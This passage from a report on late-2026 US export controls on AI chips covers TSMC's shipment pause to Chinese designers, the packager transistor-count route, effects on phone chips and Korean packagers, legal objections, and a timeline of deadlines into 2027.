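These reports contain the best public evidence so far that Chinese companies used the packager route for AI chips. 박 writes that some of them received chips without a licence after independent packaging and test companies confirmed that the products were outside the controls. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify how their chips were made. None of this shows that a packager gave a false transistor count. The chips may have been too weak to need a licence,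 or may have been controlled chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors.

#### Phone and car chips

The halt also affects products that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for smartphones, televisions and cars among those at risk. Xiaomi's phone processor, at 19 billion, would have passed a packager's transistor count in October but now needs a licence.

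An industry source told the Financial Times that US officials would probably license consumer phone chips, but that waiting for the licences could seriously disrupt production. Approval is not guaranteed, because the more lenient review policy of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, and BIS had previously presumed it would refuse other applications to send 3A090.a chips to China. To license the phone chips, BIS would have to treat chips that are only presumed to fall under 3A090.a differently from real AI accelerators.

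TSMC is also holding some orders from designers outside China while it checks them, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report. Some of these customers may qualify as authorized designers and lose only a few weeks.

Work already under way is another problem. BIS allowed 30 days, subject to conditions, for certain shipments that were en route when the rule took effect. But a foundry takes several months to make a wafer, so many orders placed under the old rule were still in the factory. Wafers that had already reached a packager may be stuck there, because the packager has to rebut the presumption again when it ships the finished chips, and it can no longer do so for a Chinese designer.

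### Korean concerns and legal objections

Korean companies have more at stake than most because Samsung is both a foundry and an approved packager, and BIS has narrowed two routes it could use. ETNews reports fears that the rule will hurt Samsung's foundry business and local packagers. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the counting routes.

The damage to the packagers is probably uneven. Doosan Tesna and Steco had little use for the packager route, but Nepes and SFA Semicon have more to lose if they were hoping for orders from Chinese or Southeast Asian designers. Korean chip designers keep all three routes because Korea is in Group A:5. Neither Samsung nor the packagers have published an estimate of lost sales.

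The Straits Times reported that China had warned of retaliation and that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had offered to facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips.

The lawyers have mainly criticized BIS's statements about the legality of earlier cloud arrangements. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster urged packagers to review their contracts and customer checks promptly and to consider submitting comments.

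### Dates ahead

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2026 | The 30-day allowance for shipments already en route ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status |
| 1 January 2027 | The transistor limit for packages without HBM rises from 30 to 35 billion |
| 10 January 2027 | The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments on the November 2026 rule close |
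| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving large Chinese customers need a licence to continue |
| 29 June 2027 | Authorized status ends for designers that applied on 31 December and are still waiting |

The deadline for comments is firm. It falls on 19 January because the 60-day period ends on 18 January, a federal holiday. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) sets the date when the Affiliates Rule's suspension ends, but BIS could extend the suspension again.

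The designers' deadline, which BIS set in April 2026, and the new transistor limit also appear to stand. BIS mentions no change to either in its summary of the November rule. But both are in Note 1, which BIS has just amended, so companies should check the new text before relying on them.

The higher limit will help fewer companies than it would have under the old rule. A Chinese phone processor with 32 billion transistors was too large for a packager to clear in 2026. Under the old rule, a packager could have cleared it from 1 January 2027, but now it needs a licence whatever the limit is.

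Packagers could regain some work after the designers' deadline, because designers that lose their authorized status before BIS approves them will need a transistor count. A Taiwanese designer with a Singaporean parent would not have that option, because BIS no longer accepts a count for such a designer's chips.
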